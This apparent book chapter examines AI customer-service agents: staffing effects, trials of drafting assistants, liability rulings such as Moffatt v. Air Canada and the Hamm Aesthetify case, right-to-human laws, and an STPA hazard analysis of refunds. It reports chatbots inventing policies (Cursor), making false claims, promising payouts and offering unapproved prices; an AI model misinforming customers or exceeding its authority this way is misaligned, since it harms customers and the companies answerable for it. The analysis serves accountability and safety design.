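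People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* (2026) points out that Australian law generally doesn't require a company to consult contractors' workers about redundancies. The bank says it has hired more than 140 people for its Australian contact centres this year, which may help if it has misjudged the workload again. But the workers in Johannesburg had no comparable way to challenge its figures.

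### What the staff are left with

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 enquiries a day. Of these, 700 are routine and take an operator 4 minutes each, and 300 are difficult and take 15 minutes each. That is about 122 hours of work. An agent then takes over 600 of the routine enquiries. The operators have 60% fewer cases, but the average case now takes them 12 minutes instead of 7, so they still have 82 hours of work. If the manager cuts the team by 60% to match the number of cases, the remaining operators have only 49 hours to do it.

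The example assumes that the agent takes the easy cases, which is how companies describe their plans. Commonwealth Bank told the union that its bot would let staff concentrate on "more complex customer queries". The effect on staff follows by arithmetic, but its size at either company is unknown, because the share of chats an agent handles doesn't show how long the others take. The trial by Wang and colleagues doesn't provide an estimate either, because their agent took too few chats to change the operators' other work much.

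The idea that support staff will lose skill is inferred from other industries. Bainbridge's evidence came from plants and cockpits, where the operators had at least learned to run the process by hand. At a support desk, beginners learn on the routine cases. An operator who starts after the agent has taken these over has to handle the lamp that arrived broken twice without ever having handled a simple breakage. IBTimes UK reports that IBM cut entry-level hiring and was short of experienced people several years later. This is IBM's account of its whole workforce, but a support team could have the same problem.

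Knowledge of exceptions probably leaves with the staff too, though this is harder to observe because a company can't easily list knowledge it no longer has. Written rules rarely cover details such as one carrier marking a parcel "delivered" when it is at a pick-up point. An operator learns this from customers' complaints and tells her colleagues. If a fifth of a team leaves every year and nobody replaces them, about half of the original members have gone after three years, and no newcomers have learned from them. An AI system can preserve some of this knowledge if the company trains it on old chats, as Alibaba did with an assistant for its operators, but those chats won't help when the carrier later changes its terms.

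The union reported overtime and team leaders answering phones, as one would expect when a team has no spare capacity, although its report includes no call figures. In the invented shop, operators with 82 hours available could cover two-thirds of all enquiries if the agent broke down for a day, while the team that the manager cut by 60% could cover two-fifths.

Klarna's on-demand workers are one answer to this, because they cost little when the company doesn't need them. Klarna hoped to recruit students and people in rural areas. These workers would help most in a surge of simple questions, because somebody who logs in a few times a month will struggle with the difficult cases an agent leaves behind. Ingka Group, which operates most Ikea stores, kept more experience in the company. Its chatbot handles about 47% of enquiries, and according to IBTimes UK it retrained many employees as interior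 design advisers instead of cutting around 8,500 jobs. Those advisers still know the products and could presumably return to the phones for a week, but Ingka could keep them only because it had other paying work for them.

### When AI advises and a person answers

When an AI system only drafts suggestions, the operator still handles every case, so she stays in practice.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of this arrangement, compared support operators with and without an assistant that a software company had introduced in stages. In data on roughly 5,000 operators, those with the assistant solved about 15% more problems an hour. The less skilled and less experienced gained most, apparently because the assistant passed on the habits of better colleagues. The assistant used a GPT model that predates ChatGPT, so the figure is not an estimate for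 current systems.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Alibaba with 5,940 Taobao marketplace operators who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in January and February 2024, 2,895 of them had an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. They could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. The others worked as before. The two groups together handled 2.56 million chats.

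Access to the assistant reduced the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, or about six seconds. Ratings rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly.

These effects are small partly because operators used the drafts in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of using the assistant:

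effect of use = effect of access / increase in use caused by access.

For ratings, this gives 0.042 / 0.23, or about 0.18 points. The calculation is valid only if access to the drafts makes no difference to operators who ignore them. The researchers checked operators who never used a draft and found no significant change in their results.

Repeat contacts stayed at the same level because operators using the assistant could still grant only what Alibaba's rules had allowed before. An operator who may not refund the coffee machine can use the assistant to refuse faster and more politely, but the customer still does not get the £240 back.

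Ni and colleagues also divided the operators into fifths by their pre-trial ratings. The table shows the effect of access for each group.

| Earlier ratings | Change in rating | Length of chat | Repeat contact within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.812 | −5.9% | not significant |
| Second fifth | +0.185 | not significant | not significant |
| Third fifth | +0.076 | −2.3% | not significant |
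| Fourth fifth | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Highest fifth | −0.283 | not significant | +0.9 percentage points |

The weakest operators gained most, as in the earlier study, but here the best ones got worse. Part of this pattern could arise without any assistant, because ratings depend partly on luck. Operators with the worst ratings in one month tend to improve in the next, and those with the best tend to slip. Comparing operators in the same fifth with and without the assistant removes this effect, but only if the calculation allows each fifth to have its own trend over time.

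The sizes of the changes in rating are also suspicious. If we count the fourth group's change as zero, the five changes average +0.158, almost four times the overall effect. The groups may have contributed different amounts of data, so this average need not match the overall effect, but the direction of the results is still more believable than their size.

The best operators took 8.6% longer to reply when they used the assistant, and the share of their customers who contacted Alibaba again within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. Weaker evidence suggests that they also spent more time in their other open chats. Half of their switches to another chat were to one that was just beginning. Ni and colleagues infer that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked. It may have made opening a new chat so easy that the customer an operator was already serving had to wait. A company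 could therefore offer the assistant to beginners and let its best operators switch it off.

Customers whose operators used the assistant wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures. Ni and colleagues count this as less work for the customer. In a dispute, it could also mean less evidence, since a shop may need to see a photograph of a smashed lamp before it agrees to pay.

### The case for full automation

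In a team of a hundred operators, cutting the time per chat by 1.1% saves about one job. A company that wants much lower costs has to let the agent handle whole cases. Klarna's claim of 853 jobs may be too high, but even a quarter of that would far exceed what the adviser saved at Alibaba.

Customers also benefit, because Klarna's assistant works around the clock in more than 35 languages. Without it, someone whose payment fails at three in the morning might have to wait until the office opens, and even then there may be no one who speaks her language. For a question with one correct answer, such as when the next instalment is due, an immediate reply from an agent is better service than waiting for a person.

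Human service is also a lower standard than critics of automation tend to assume. Before Alibaba introduced the adviser, 35% of the ratings customers gave to chats were one or two out of five. Across the trial, 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days. The later trial by Wang and colleagues found no clear rise in repeat contact when a supervised agent took standard problems, although it could not rule one out. It is therefore plausible that supervised agents resolve standard problems as well as staff do. There is no comparable evidence for difficult problems, and Klarna's figures do not separate the two kinds.

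A company can automate most routine cases and still limit the damage to its staff's skills by sending operators a random tenth of those cases. Beginners would have cases to learn on, and experienced operators would notice when a carrier changed its terms. Because the cases are assigned at random, the company could also compare the agent with people on the same kind of problem, which Klarna's averages don't allow. In the invented shop, this would take four of the forty staff hours that the agent saves each day.

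## Moffatt v. Air Canada: who answers for what an agent tells a customer

A company that uses an agent for customer service can still be held responsible when the agent tells a customer something untrue. In the best-known ruling on this, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice.

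### What the chatbot and the website said

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in their immediate family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the discount "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that said the airline would not grant the discount after the trip.

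Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about CA$380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed whether Moffatt could claim it afterwards. The employee could have corrected the chatbot's mistake, but may not have known about it.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and later a ticket back for $845.38, and applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

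### How the tribunal decided

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which means causing somebody a loss through a careless false statement. Moffatt had to show that five things were more likely true than not.

| What Moffatt had to show | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| The airline owed a duty of care | It did, because it was serving a consumer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The chatbot contradicted the airline's own page, and an employee had admitted the problem |
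| The airline was careless | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Relying on the statement was reasonable | A customer has no reason to know which part of a website is right |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's reading of the argument, though press reports often attribute it to the airline. He held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the company was as responsible for it as for any other page.

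The airline also pointed out that the linked page was correct. Rivers answered that the airline had given no reason why customers should check one part of its website against another. Finally, the airline relied on the terms of its contract with passengers, but it had not submitted them, so he rejected that defence too.

Air Canada had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages should have been $20 higher, because the tribunal made two mistakes in its addition. The tickets cost $1,640.36 together, not $1,630.36, and the discounted outward flight would have cost $464.23, not $474.23. The correct calculation is

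1,640.36 − (464.23 + 505.25) = $670.88.

The tribunal's method of calculating damages is more questionable than its arithmetic. It wanted to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the wrong advice, and it awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid for the tickets and their market value. It took the bereavement fare as the market value, although other passengers presumably paid full price for similar seats. In effect, Moffatt received the discount that the chatbot had promised. A court could reason differently. The distinction between compensating a loss and enforcing a promise matters more once agents can make offers.

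### How far the ruling reaches

No court has to follow the decision, which, as Business Law Today points out, did not come from a court. In a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. It may still persuade judges. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think that South African courts could adopt similar reasoning, although none had decided such a case when they wrote.

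Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have followed a script. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

The tribunal also did not say how much care would have been enough. Suppose an airline tests its agent on 10,000 questions, corrects every mistake it finds, and the agent then misleads one passenger. Negligence depends on whether the airline was careful, so the passenger might lose. Under strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, the airline would pay. For a company whose agent is right 99.9% of the time, whether careful testing is a defense is the most important question the ruling leaves open.

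### Later rulings in Germany and China

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, examined the technology more closely in a judgment of 12 May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. The chatbot on Aesthetify's website told users that the two doctors who manage the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were not, and the website itself had never said they were. Verbraucherzentrale NRW later published the judgment.

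Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had built it and trained it using only correct material. The court held that the chatbot's statements were the company's own conduct, because the company had chosen to use it and could influence what it said. The judges inferred this influence from what happened after the association complained. The company had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally and added a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist, and the false answers stopped.

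This reasoning is uncomfortable for companies, since almost any mistake looks preventable once somebody has written a filter for it. But the court also explained that Aesthetify should have expected this question, because people considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know about the surgeon's qualifications. The judges left open whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions.

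The court banned the false claims and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. No patient had asked for damages, so the case doesn't show what a misled customer could recover. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final because the company may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Another German court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. In a response quoted in Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*, Google said that this ruling is not yet final either.

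The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in January 2026. A user had asked an AI app about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it promised to pay him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. According to Sixth Tone, the court dismissed the claim because the AI cannot make legally binding declarations and its developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG explains that a wrong answer isn't enough for liability in Chinese courts, which also ask whether the provider was at fault, for example by failing to warn users clearly.

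The facts explain part of the difference. The Chinese app answered questions about anything, and its developer had no connection to the university. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares, which a customer can expect the company to know. A Chinese shop whose agent promised a refund for the shop's own goods might therefore still lose. But the judges do seem to disagree about what users should know. Clear warnings help a provider in China. The court in Hamm, however, found that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and doubted that Aesthetify would have installed a chatbot that customers distrusted.

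DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets the Canadian and German cases as a possible trend towards strict liability in practice. It found no similar ruling in the United States. However, a California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly to blame.

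### When the agent makes a promise or acts

Air Canada's chatbot could only give information, so *Moffatt* doesn't help determine whether a company can recover a refund wrongly granted by an agent with access to the payment system. In that situation the company, rather than the customer, has to ask for money back. In common-law countries, a payer can generally reclaim a mistaken payment unless the recipient has honestly spent it in a way that makes repayment unfair.

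Promises are a harder case. Suppose the online shop's agent promises the customer with the missing coffee machine a £240 refund and another £50 for her trouble, although the business rules allow neither. If she sues for misrepresentation, she has to show what she lost by believing the agent, and merely expecting the £50 does not count as a loss. If a court considers the promise binding, she gets the full £290.

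Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* lists the legal theories that might apply. Under apparent authority, a company can be bound by a promise if it gave customers reason to believe that its representative was allowed to make it. Estoppel can stop a company from going back on a statement that someone has relied on. Legal authority is different from the permissions in the shop's software. The payment system may block the £50, but the agent can still offer it in the chat.

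The article adds that an agent can create a legal problem without saying anything false. If a customer writes to dispute a charge and the agent doesn't pass the dispute on, the company may miss a legal deadline for dealing with it.

Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that Zack Giacomelli received text messages from "Quinn from BMW Toronto" offering him $27,162.79 for his car. A salesperson then told him that Quinn was a chatbot and that the real offer was $20,000. The dealer honoured the first offer after the broadcaster CBC asked about it, so no court had to decide whether that offer was binding. According to the sales manager, Quinn was only meant to pass on offers made by staff, but it had apparently treated the outstanding loan amount as one.

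An agent can also understate what a customer is entitled to. In April 2025, the support bot of Cursor, which makes programming software, told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the bot had invented this policy and that a co-founder publicly corrected it. The contract had not changed, but a customer who believed the bot could have paid for a second subscription. She would be unlikely to sue, because she wouldn't know the bot was wrong. The same article reports that FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has told firms to develop procedures for agents that may act beyond what the user intended.

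None of these cases involved a customer with her own agent, and courts might expect more of such a customer. Rivers excused Moffatt from comparing two web pages, but software can open the linked page in a second, so relying on the chatbot alone might no longer be reasonable. A customer's agent could also keep rewording a request for a forbidden refund until the shop's agent grants it. The issue of leading questions, which the Hamm court left open, would then become important. A shop could avoid much of this uncertainty by telling customers that only a confirmation from its order system is binding, and by having that system check each offer against the business rules.

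Misrepresentation also does not cover people who never spoke to the agent. The Instagram users who lost their accounts through Meta's support tool had not relied on anything it said, so they would need a different claim, such as one for careless security.

### Disclosure and human oversight

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required suppliers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1609 will bar companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, and will require them to disclose what it is if a reasonable person would probably be misled. A 2018 California law already bans bots that deceive people to make a sale, but only if the deception is intentional. These laws address cases like a chatbot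 that negotiates by text under the name Quinn, but they don't apply to a Toronto dealer's local customers.

Disclosure may make customers more careful, but it doesn't show them which answers are wrong. If it also freed companies from liability, they could make customers pay for their agents' mistakes just by adding a line at the top of the chat.

The AI Act has stricter requirements for high-risk systems. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and must address automation bias. Organisations that deploy them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment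 entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Ordinary customer service, such as answering questions about an order or handling a refund, is not on the list of high-risk uses, so it is normally exempt from the oversight rules however many customers the agent serves. The list includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy, setting prices for life and health insurance, and deciding who gets public benefits. A support agent that explains a late instalment would usually fall outside the list, but it would probably be covered if it also decided whether the customer gets another loan.

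Emotion recognition is also on the list, but the Act's definition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a person's voice. A program that detects anger in a caller's voice would probably be high-risk, whereas Alibaba's program, which looked for frustration in written messages, would not, even though the customer's problem may be the same.

### The right to reach a person

Some legislators have started to directly regulate customers' access to a person. California's governor signed the state's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), on 28 September. Besides the disclosure rule, it requires large companies to let customers ask for a human operator during business hours. The company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. After that, no single wait should exceed 15 minutes, and the total wait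 should stay under an hour.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. If every customer who waits too long counts as a violation, a company could owe nearly $10 million for a thousand of them, but the law doesn't make clear how to count violations. Companies meet the law's effort requirement if they use "commercially reasonable" methods to comply. The law exempts hospitals and excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and other unforeseen events.

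The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes labour unions that support the bill and argue that chatbots often fail to understand complex problems, waste customers' time and leave complaints unresolved. It also cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. The survey shows that consumers dislike chatbots, but it doesn't show that human agents solve more problems. The bill's sponsor, a union of communications workers, has an interest in protecting jobs. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), objected that the rules would be expensive and could make service worse.

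Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised the five-minute limit in an earlier version of the bill as too rigid. Waymo's backlog in the San Francisco blackout supports that objection, because a team large enough for the worst hour has little to do on most days. The final law largely addresses this objection by setting a longer limit and allowing appointments.

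A better objection is that the California law limits how long a customer waits for an operator but doesn't require that the operator be allowed to fix the problem. An operator who connects within 15 minutes satisfies the law even if she can't look up the carrier's records or refund the customer's £240.

California's food delivery law, AB 578, comes closer to requiring a result. Morehouse (2026), in *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*, explains that platforms must pay refunds to the original payment method instead of issuing credit, and must provide a person when automation cannot resolve the problem. But the customer still reaches a person only if the software detects that it has failed or the customer insists.

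Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 covers large companies and providers of basic services such as electricity. It lets customers insist on speaking to a person and requires companies to answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Companies have until the end of December 2026 to adapt. EU data protection law also lets people demand human intervention in some decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions affect them significantly. In the United States, two senators proposed in 2025 that call centres should have to tell callers whether they are talking to AI and transfer them to an American call centre on request, but Congress has not passed this.

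Software suppliers are adapting too. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes escalation cheaper for the deploying organisation, but Zendesk earns more when its agent finishes the conversation without a human.

### Blaming the nearest person

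A right to human help puts an operator between the agent and the customer, and the operator may then take the blame for what the agent did. Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

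One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly with unreliable speed readings. Much of the later discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes rather than on the automation that had returned control to them in those conditions.

When a customer sues, liability law works against this pattern, because the company pays and cannot shift the liability to a clerk. The clerk can still take the blame inside the company, through her ratings, pay or dismissal. An operator at Alibaba who took over an angry customer's chat could get a bad rating for a conversation the agent had already spoiled. The BMW dealer said that an employee's miscommunication led to Quinn's offer. That may be true, but somebody had also set up the chatbot so that it could text a customer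 an unapproved price.

Customers can be in the same position as the operators Elish wrote about, and they have even less control over an agent. Air Canada, Aesthetify and Google all argued that the person who received the false answer could have checked it.

Operators are sometimes careless, though, and a company that never held them responsible would invite more carelessness. Elish's idea doesn't rule out blaming an operator, but it doesn't determine how much blame she deserves. A reasonable test is whether she had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm. An operator who approved a refusal without opening the order may be at fault if she had five minutes to review it, but hardly if her manager expected two hundred approvals that day.

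Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, because they fail to judge reliably when an algorithm is wrong. The policies therefore legitimise faulty systems, he argues, since an agency can defend a bad algorithm by saying that a person has the last word. He would instead require agencies to justify their use of an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could review both before the system goes into use.

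The studies of operators and testers only partly support his first argument. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, but Alibaba's operators handled the agent's technical problems about as well as if they had served those customers from the start. Oversight seems to work better when a person takes over a whole case with a visible problem than when they approve actions one by one, so rejecting all human oversight would discard the useful kind too.

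His second argument is harder to answer. A right to human help protects only customers who know that the agent is wrong and persist in saying so. Suppose an agent refuses every refund for parcels left at a pick-up point, and one customer in fifty asks for an operator, who grants the refund. The shop can truthfully say that anyone may speak to a person, but the other 49 customers have lost their money.

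Green's remedy needs to be adapted for private companies, because the public doesn't vote on their refund procedures. A regulator could instead require large companies to test their oversight with planted errors and report how many the operators caught. This would cost more than naming a supervisor, and someone independent would have to choose the errors because companies might plant easy ones.

### Developer, supplier and deploying organisation

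Three companies often share the work behind one agent. A developer trains the model, a supplier builds it into customer service software, and the deploying organisation gives it rules, records and permissions. They have different means of preventing a mistake:

| Failure | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The model invents a refund policy | The developer, by training it to admit what it doesn't know, or the supplier, by checking its answers against the rules |
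| The agent applies a rule that the shop has since changed | The shop, which maintains the rules |
| The payment system accepts a refund on a stranger's order | Whoever connected the agent to that system |
| A customer asks for a person and nobody answers | The shop, which decides how many operators work |

The customer can't tell which of these happened, so there is a strong argument for letting her claim against the organisation that deployed the agent, which chose it, profits from it and has the records. The judges in Hamm took this approach when they held Aesthetify answerable for its contractor's work as well as its own. It made no difference to the consumer association's case who had trained the chatbot.

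The deploying organisation can then try to recover its loss from the supplier, but whether it succeeds usually depends on their contract. A large airline can negotiate the terms, but a small shop generally has to accept standard ones, which often limit what the supplier pays. If suppliers and developers never bear any of the loss, they have less reason to fix faults that only they can fix. California's AB 316 applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system and lets them argue about their shares of the blame, so a court can at least consider the liability of the developer, the supplier and the deploying organisation.

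Insurance can help a small company bear a loss that it can't pass on. According to PYMNTS, Lloyd's of London began offering cover in May 2025, through a start-up called Armilla, for claims against businesses whose AI products underperform. But a policy pays only after somebody makes a claim, and a customer who accepts a wrong refusal doesn't make one.

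## A hazard analysis of a refund process: finding the constraints before deployment

Hazard analysis starts before anyone uses the process, whereas courts and insurers deal with harm after it has happened. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), grew out of the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI. Analysts start with the harm that people want to avoid and work back to a limit on each person or machine that could cause it.

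### Accidents as a failure of control

Engineers traditionally divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together. In one example, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars were parked on ferries in Washington State, the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the renters could not drive off until tow trucks arrived. No part had failed, and testing the ferry and the device separately would have revealed no fault.

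Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is anyone or anything that directs a process, such as a pilot or a program. It sends commands, receives feedback and relies on a process model, its picture of the current situation. Accidents happen when the controllers fail to keep the process within its constraints, which can result from broken parts or a false process model. The Mars Polar Lander's software switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface because it mistook false signals from the leg sensors for a landing. The agent in the coffee-machine case makes a similar mistake when it takes "delivered" to mean that the customer has her parcel.

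The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained why control tends to weaken over time. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes work as movement within a space with three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers press for lower costs and employees look for ways to save effort, so both push the work towards the safety boundary. They try small changes and keep the ones that help, and on most days nothing bad happens.

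Several defences can hide this drift. Suppose a shop has three independent checks on refusals, and each misses one wrong refusal in ten. If the agent makes 1,000 wrong refusals a year, only one gets past all three checks. If one check lapses, ten get past the other two, and hardly anyone will notice the increase. If a second check lapses, 100 get through. The people who dropped the second check may have been counting on the first. Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987, where people in different parts of the shipping company had each tried to save money without seeing how their decisions combined.

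Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help for long, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. He would instead show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. He also writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." For the shop, this means measuring how many refused customers were owed money and showing the figure to the operators and their manager.

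A component test such as τ-bench takes the company's rules and records as given, whereas Leveson treats them as possible causes of an accident. Rasmussen adds that the staff and checks around the agent may be different a year later. But he drew his evidence largely from investigations of accidents, and an organisation that drifts towards the boundary of safe operation but corrects itself in time doesn't get investigated. His account therefore explains accidents well, but a manager can't use it to estimate how likely one is.

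### Losses, hazards and the control structure

In the four steps of STPA, analysts list losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the commands that could be unsafe, and look for their causes. Suppose the online shop does this before it lets an agent handle refund disputes. The shop has promised to pay valid claims within 14 days.

A loss is the loss of anything that matters to somebody with a stake in the process. The shop lists two:

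- **L1:** A customer goes without money that the shop owes her.
- **L2:** The shop pays out money that it doesn't owe.

The analysis will look only for ways the listed losses could happen, so a shop that listed only L2 would watch for large payouts and overlook wrong refusals. Operators might want to add a third loss, such as being blamed for decisions they had no time to check.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions. It has to be something that the shop can control. The shop can't control whether a customer needs her refund to pay the rent, but it can control whether it pays on time. It identifies three hazards:

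- **H1:** A valid claim is still unpaid after 14 days (leads to L1).
- **H2:** The shop has paid more on an order than it owes (leads to L2).
- **H3:** A refund is on its way to an account that isn't the customer's (leads to L1 and L2).

Leveson and Thomas turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. H1 becomes "the shop must pay every valid claim within 14 days". They also recommend constraints that limit the damage once a hazard has occurred. For example, if the shop has overpaid on an order, it must notice and stop further payment.

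The control structure shows who directs whom. At the top, the manager sets targets and staffing levels, and receives weekly figures. Engineers write the agent's instructions and set the limits in the payment system, and they receive its error messages. Operators can take over a case or suspend a rule, but they see only the cases that reach them. The agent can request a refund, refuse a claim or escalate it. It has access to the order, the carrier's record and the customer's messages. At the bottom, the payment system executes or rejects the agent's requests and reports the result.

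The customer is harder to place because nobody at the shop directs her. She doesn't direct the agent either, although her claim obliges the shop to respond. Leveson and Thomas make the same distinction for pilots, who can force air traffic control to react by declaring an emergency but have no authority over it.

Drawing the structure already reveals a flaw. The customer tells the agent that no parcel came, but the agent has no authority to suspend the rule on deliveries. The operators have that authority but never see the refused claims. Leveson and Thomas say a drawing can make this kind of flaw obvious, where feedback reaches someone who can't act on it instead of someone who can.

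### The four ways a refund can be unsafe

The analysts then take each command in the structure and consider when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the command "issue refund", this could produce the following constraints:

| Unsafe form | Situation | Constraint | Enforcer | Feedback signal |
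|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not given (H1) | The carrier recorded a delivery, but the customer never got the parcel | The agent must not refuse a claim without evidence that the customer has the parcel | Case software, which sends claims without evidence to an operator | Calls to a sample of refused customers a week later |
| Wrongly given (H2) | The agent requests more than the customer paid | Refunds on an order must not exceed the original charge | Payment system | Number of rejected requests |
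| Wrong time or order (H2) | The customer's bank is already reversing the payment | The shop must not refund an order while a reversal is pending | Payment system, which locks the order | The bank's notices, compared daily with refunds |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long (H1, H2) | A bulk refund misses some affected orders or goes on to include others | A bulk refund must cover every order on an approved list and no others | Payment system, using a list that an operator has approved | Orders paid, compared with the list |

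The missing refund is the hardest to prevent, because software can't block a request that was never made. The constraint therefore applies to the agent's command to refuse a claim. The shop also needs a timer that sends any claim still open after ten days to an operator, in case the agent neither pays nor refuses. The shop can also use the analysis to estimate how much operator time this will take. If the agent tries to refuse 100 claims a day and 30 of them lack a signature or other evidence, operators who need four minutes for each will spend two hours a day on them.

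The oversized refund is on the list even though the payment system already caps refunds. Leveson and Thomas insist on including such cases because a safeguard may fail or be inadequate. Somebody may also decide to remove the cap, but a record of the hazard would let them see first what the cap prevents. The shop could also count rejected requests to learn how often its agent requests too large a refund.

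The cap doesn't stop the agent from refunding a customer who has her coffee machine and lies about it. The shop could require evidence for refunds as well as for refusals, but then many claims would have no evidence either way. STPA reveals the need to decide whether the customer or the shop bears the loss in those cases, but somebody must still make that decision.

Each new constraint needs the same analysis as the command it restricts, because it can create a hazard of its own. If a customer complains to both the shop and her bank, and the bank reverses the £240 payment on the same day that the agent refunds it, she receives £480. Locking the order prevents this, but if the bank turns her down and nobody removes the lock, she gets nothing. The system therefore has to reopen her claim with the shop automatically when the bank refuses.

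The fourth form, stopping too soon or continuing too long, applies not to a single refund but to an operation that takes time, such as refunding the 5,000 customers affected by the carrier's faulty scanners. If the program stops after 3,000, the other 2,000 customers go unpaid. If its instruction is to refund every disputed delivery by that carrier, it will keep paying after the scanners are working again.

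Leveson and Thomas call the four forms "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe command fits one of them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses six forms to cover much the same cases, separating order from timing and early stops from late ones. But there is no such complete list of the situations in which a command is unsafe. If nobody at the meeting knows that the carrier leaves parcels at pick-up points, the analysts may accept a scan at the pick-up point as evidence of delivery. The shop should therefore invite the operators who deal with that carrier's customers.

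### How a manager's target can cause a wrong refusal

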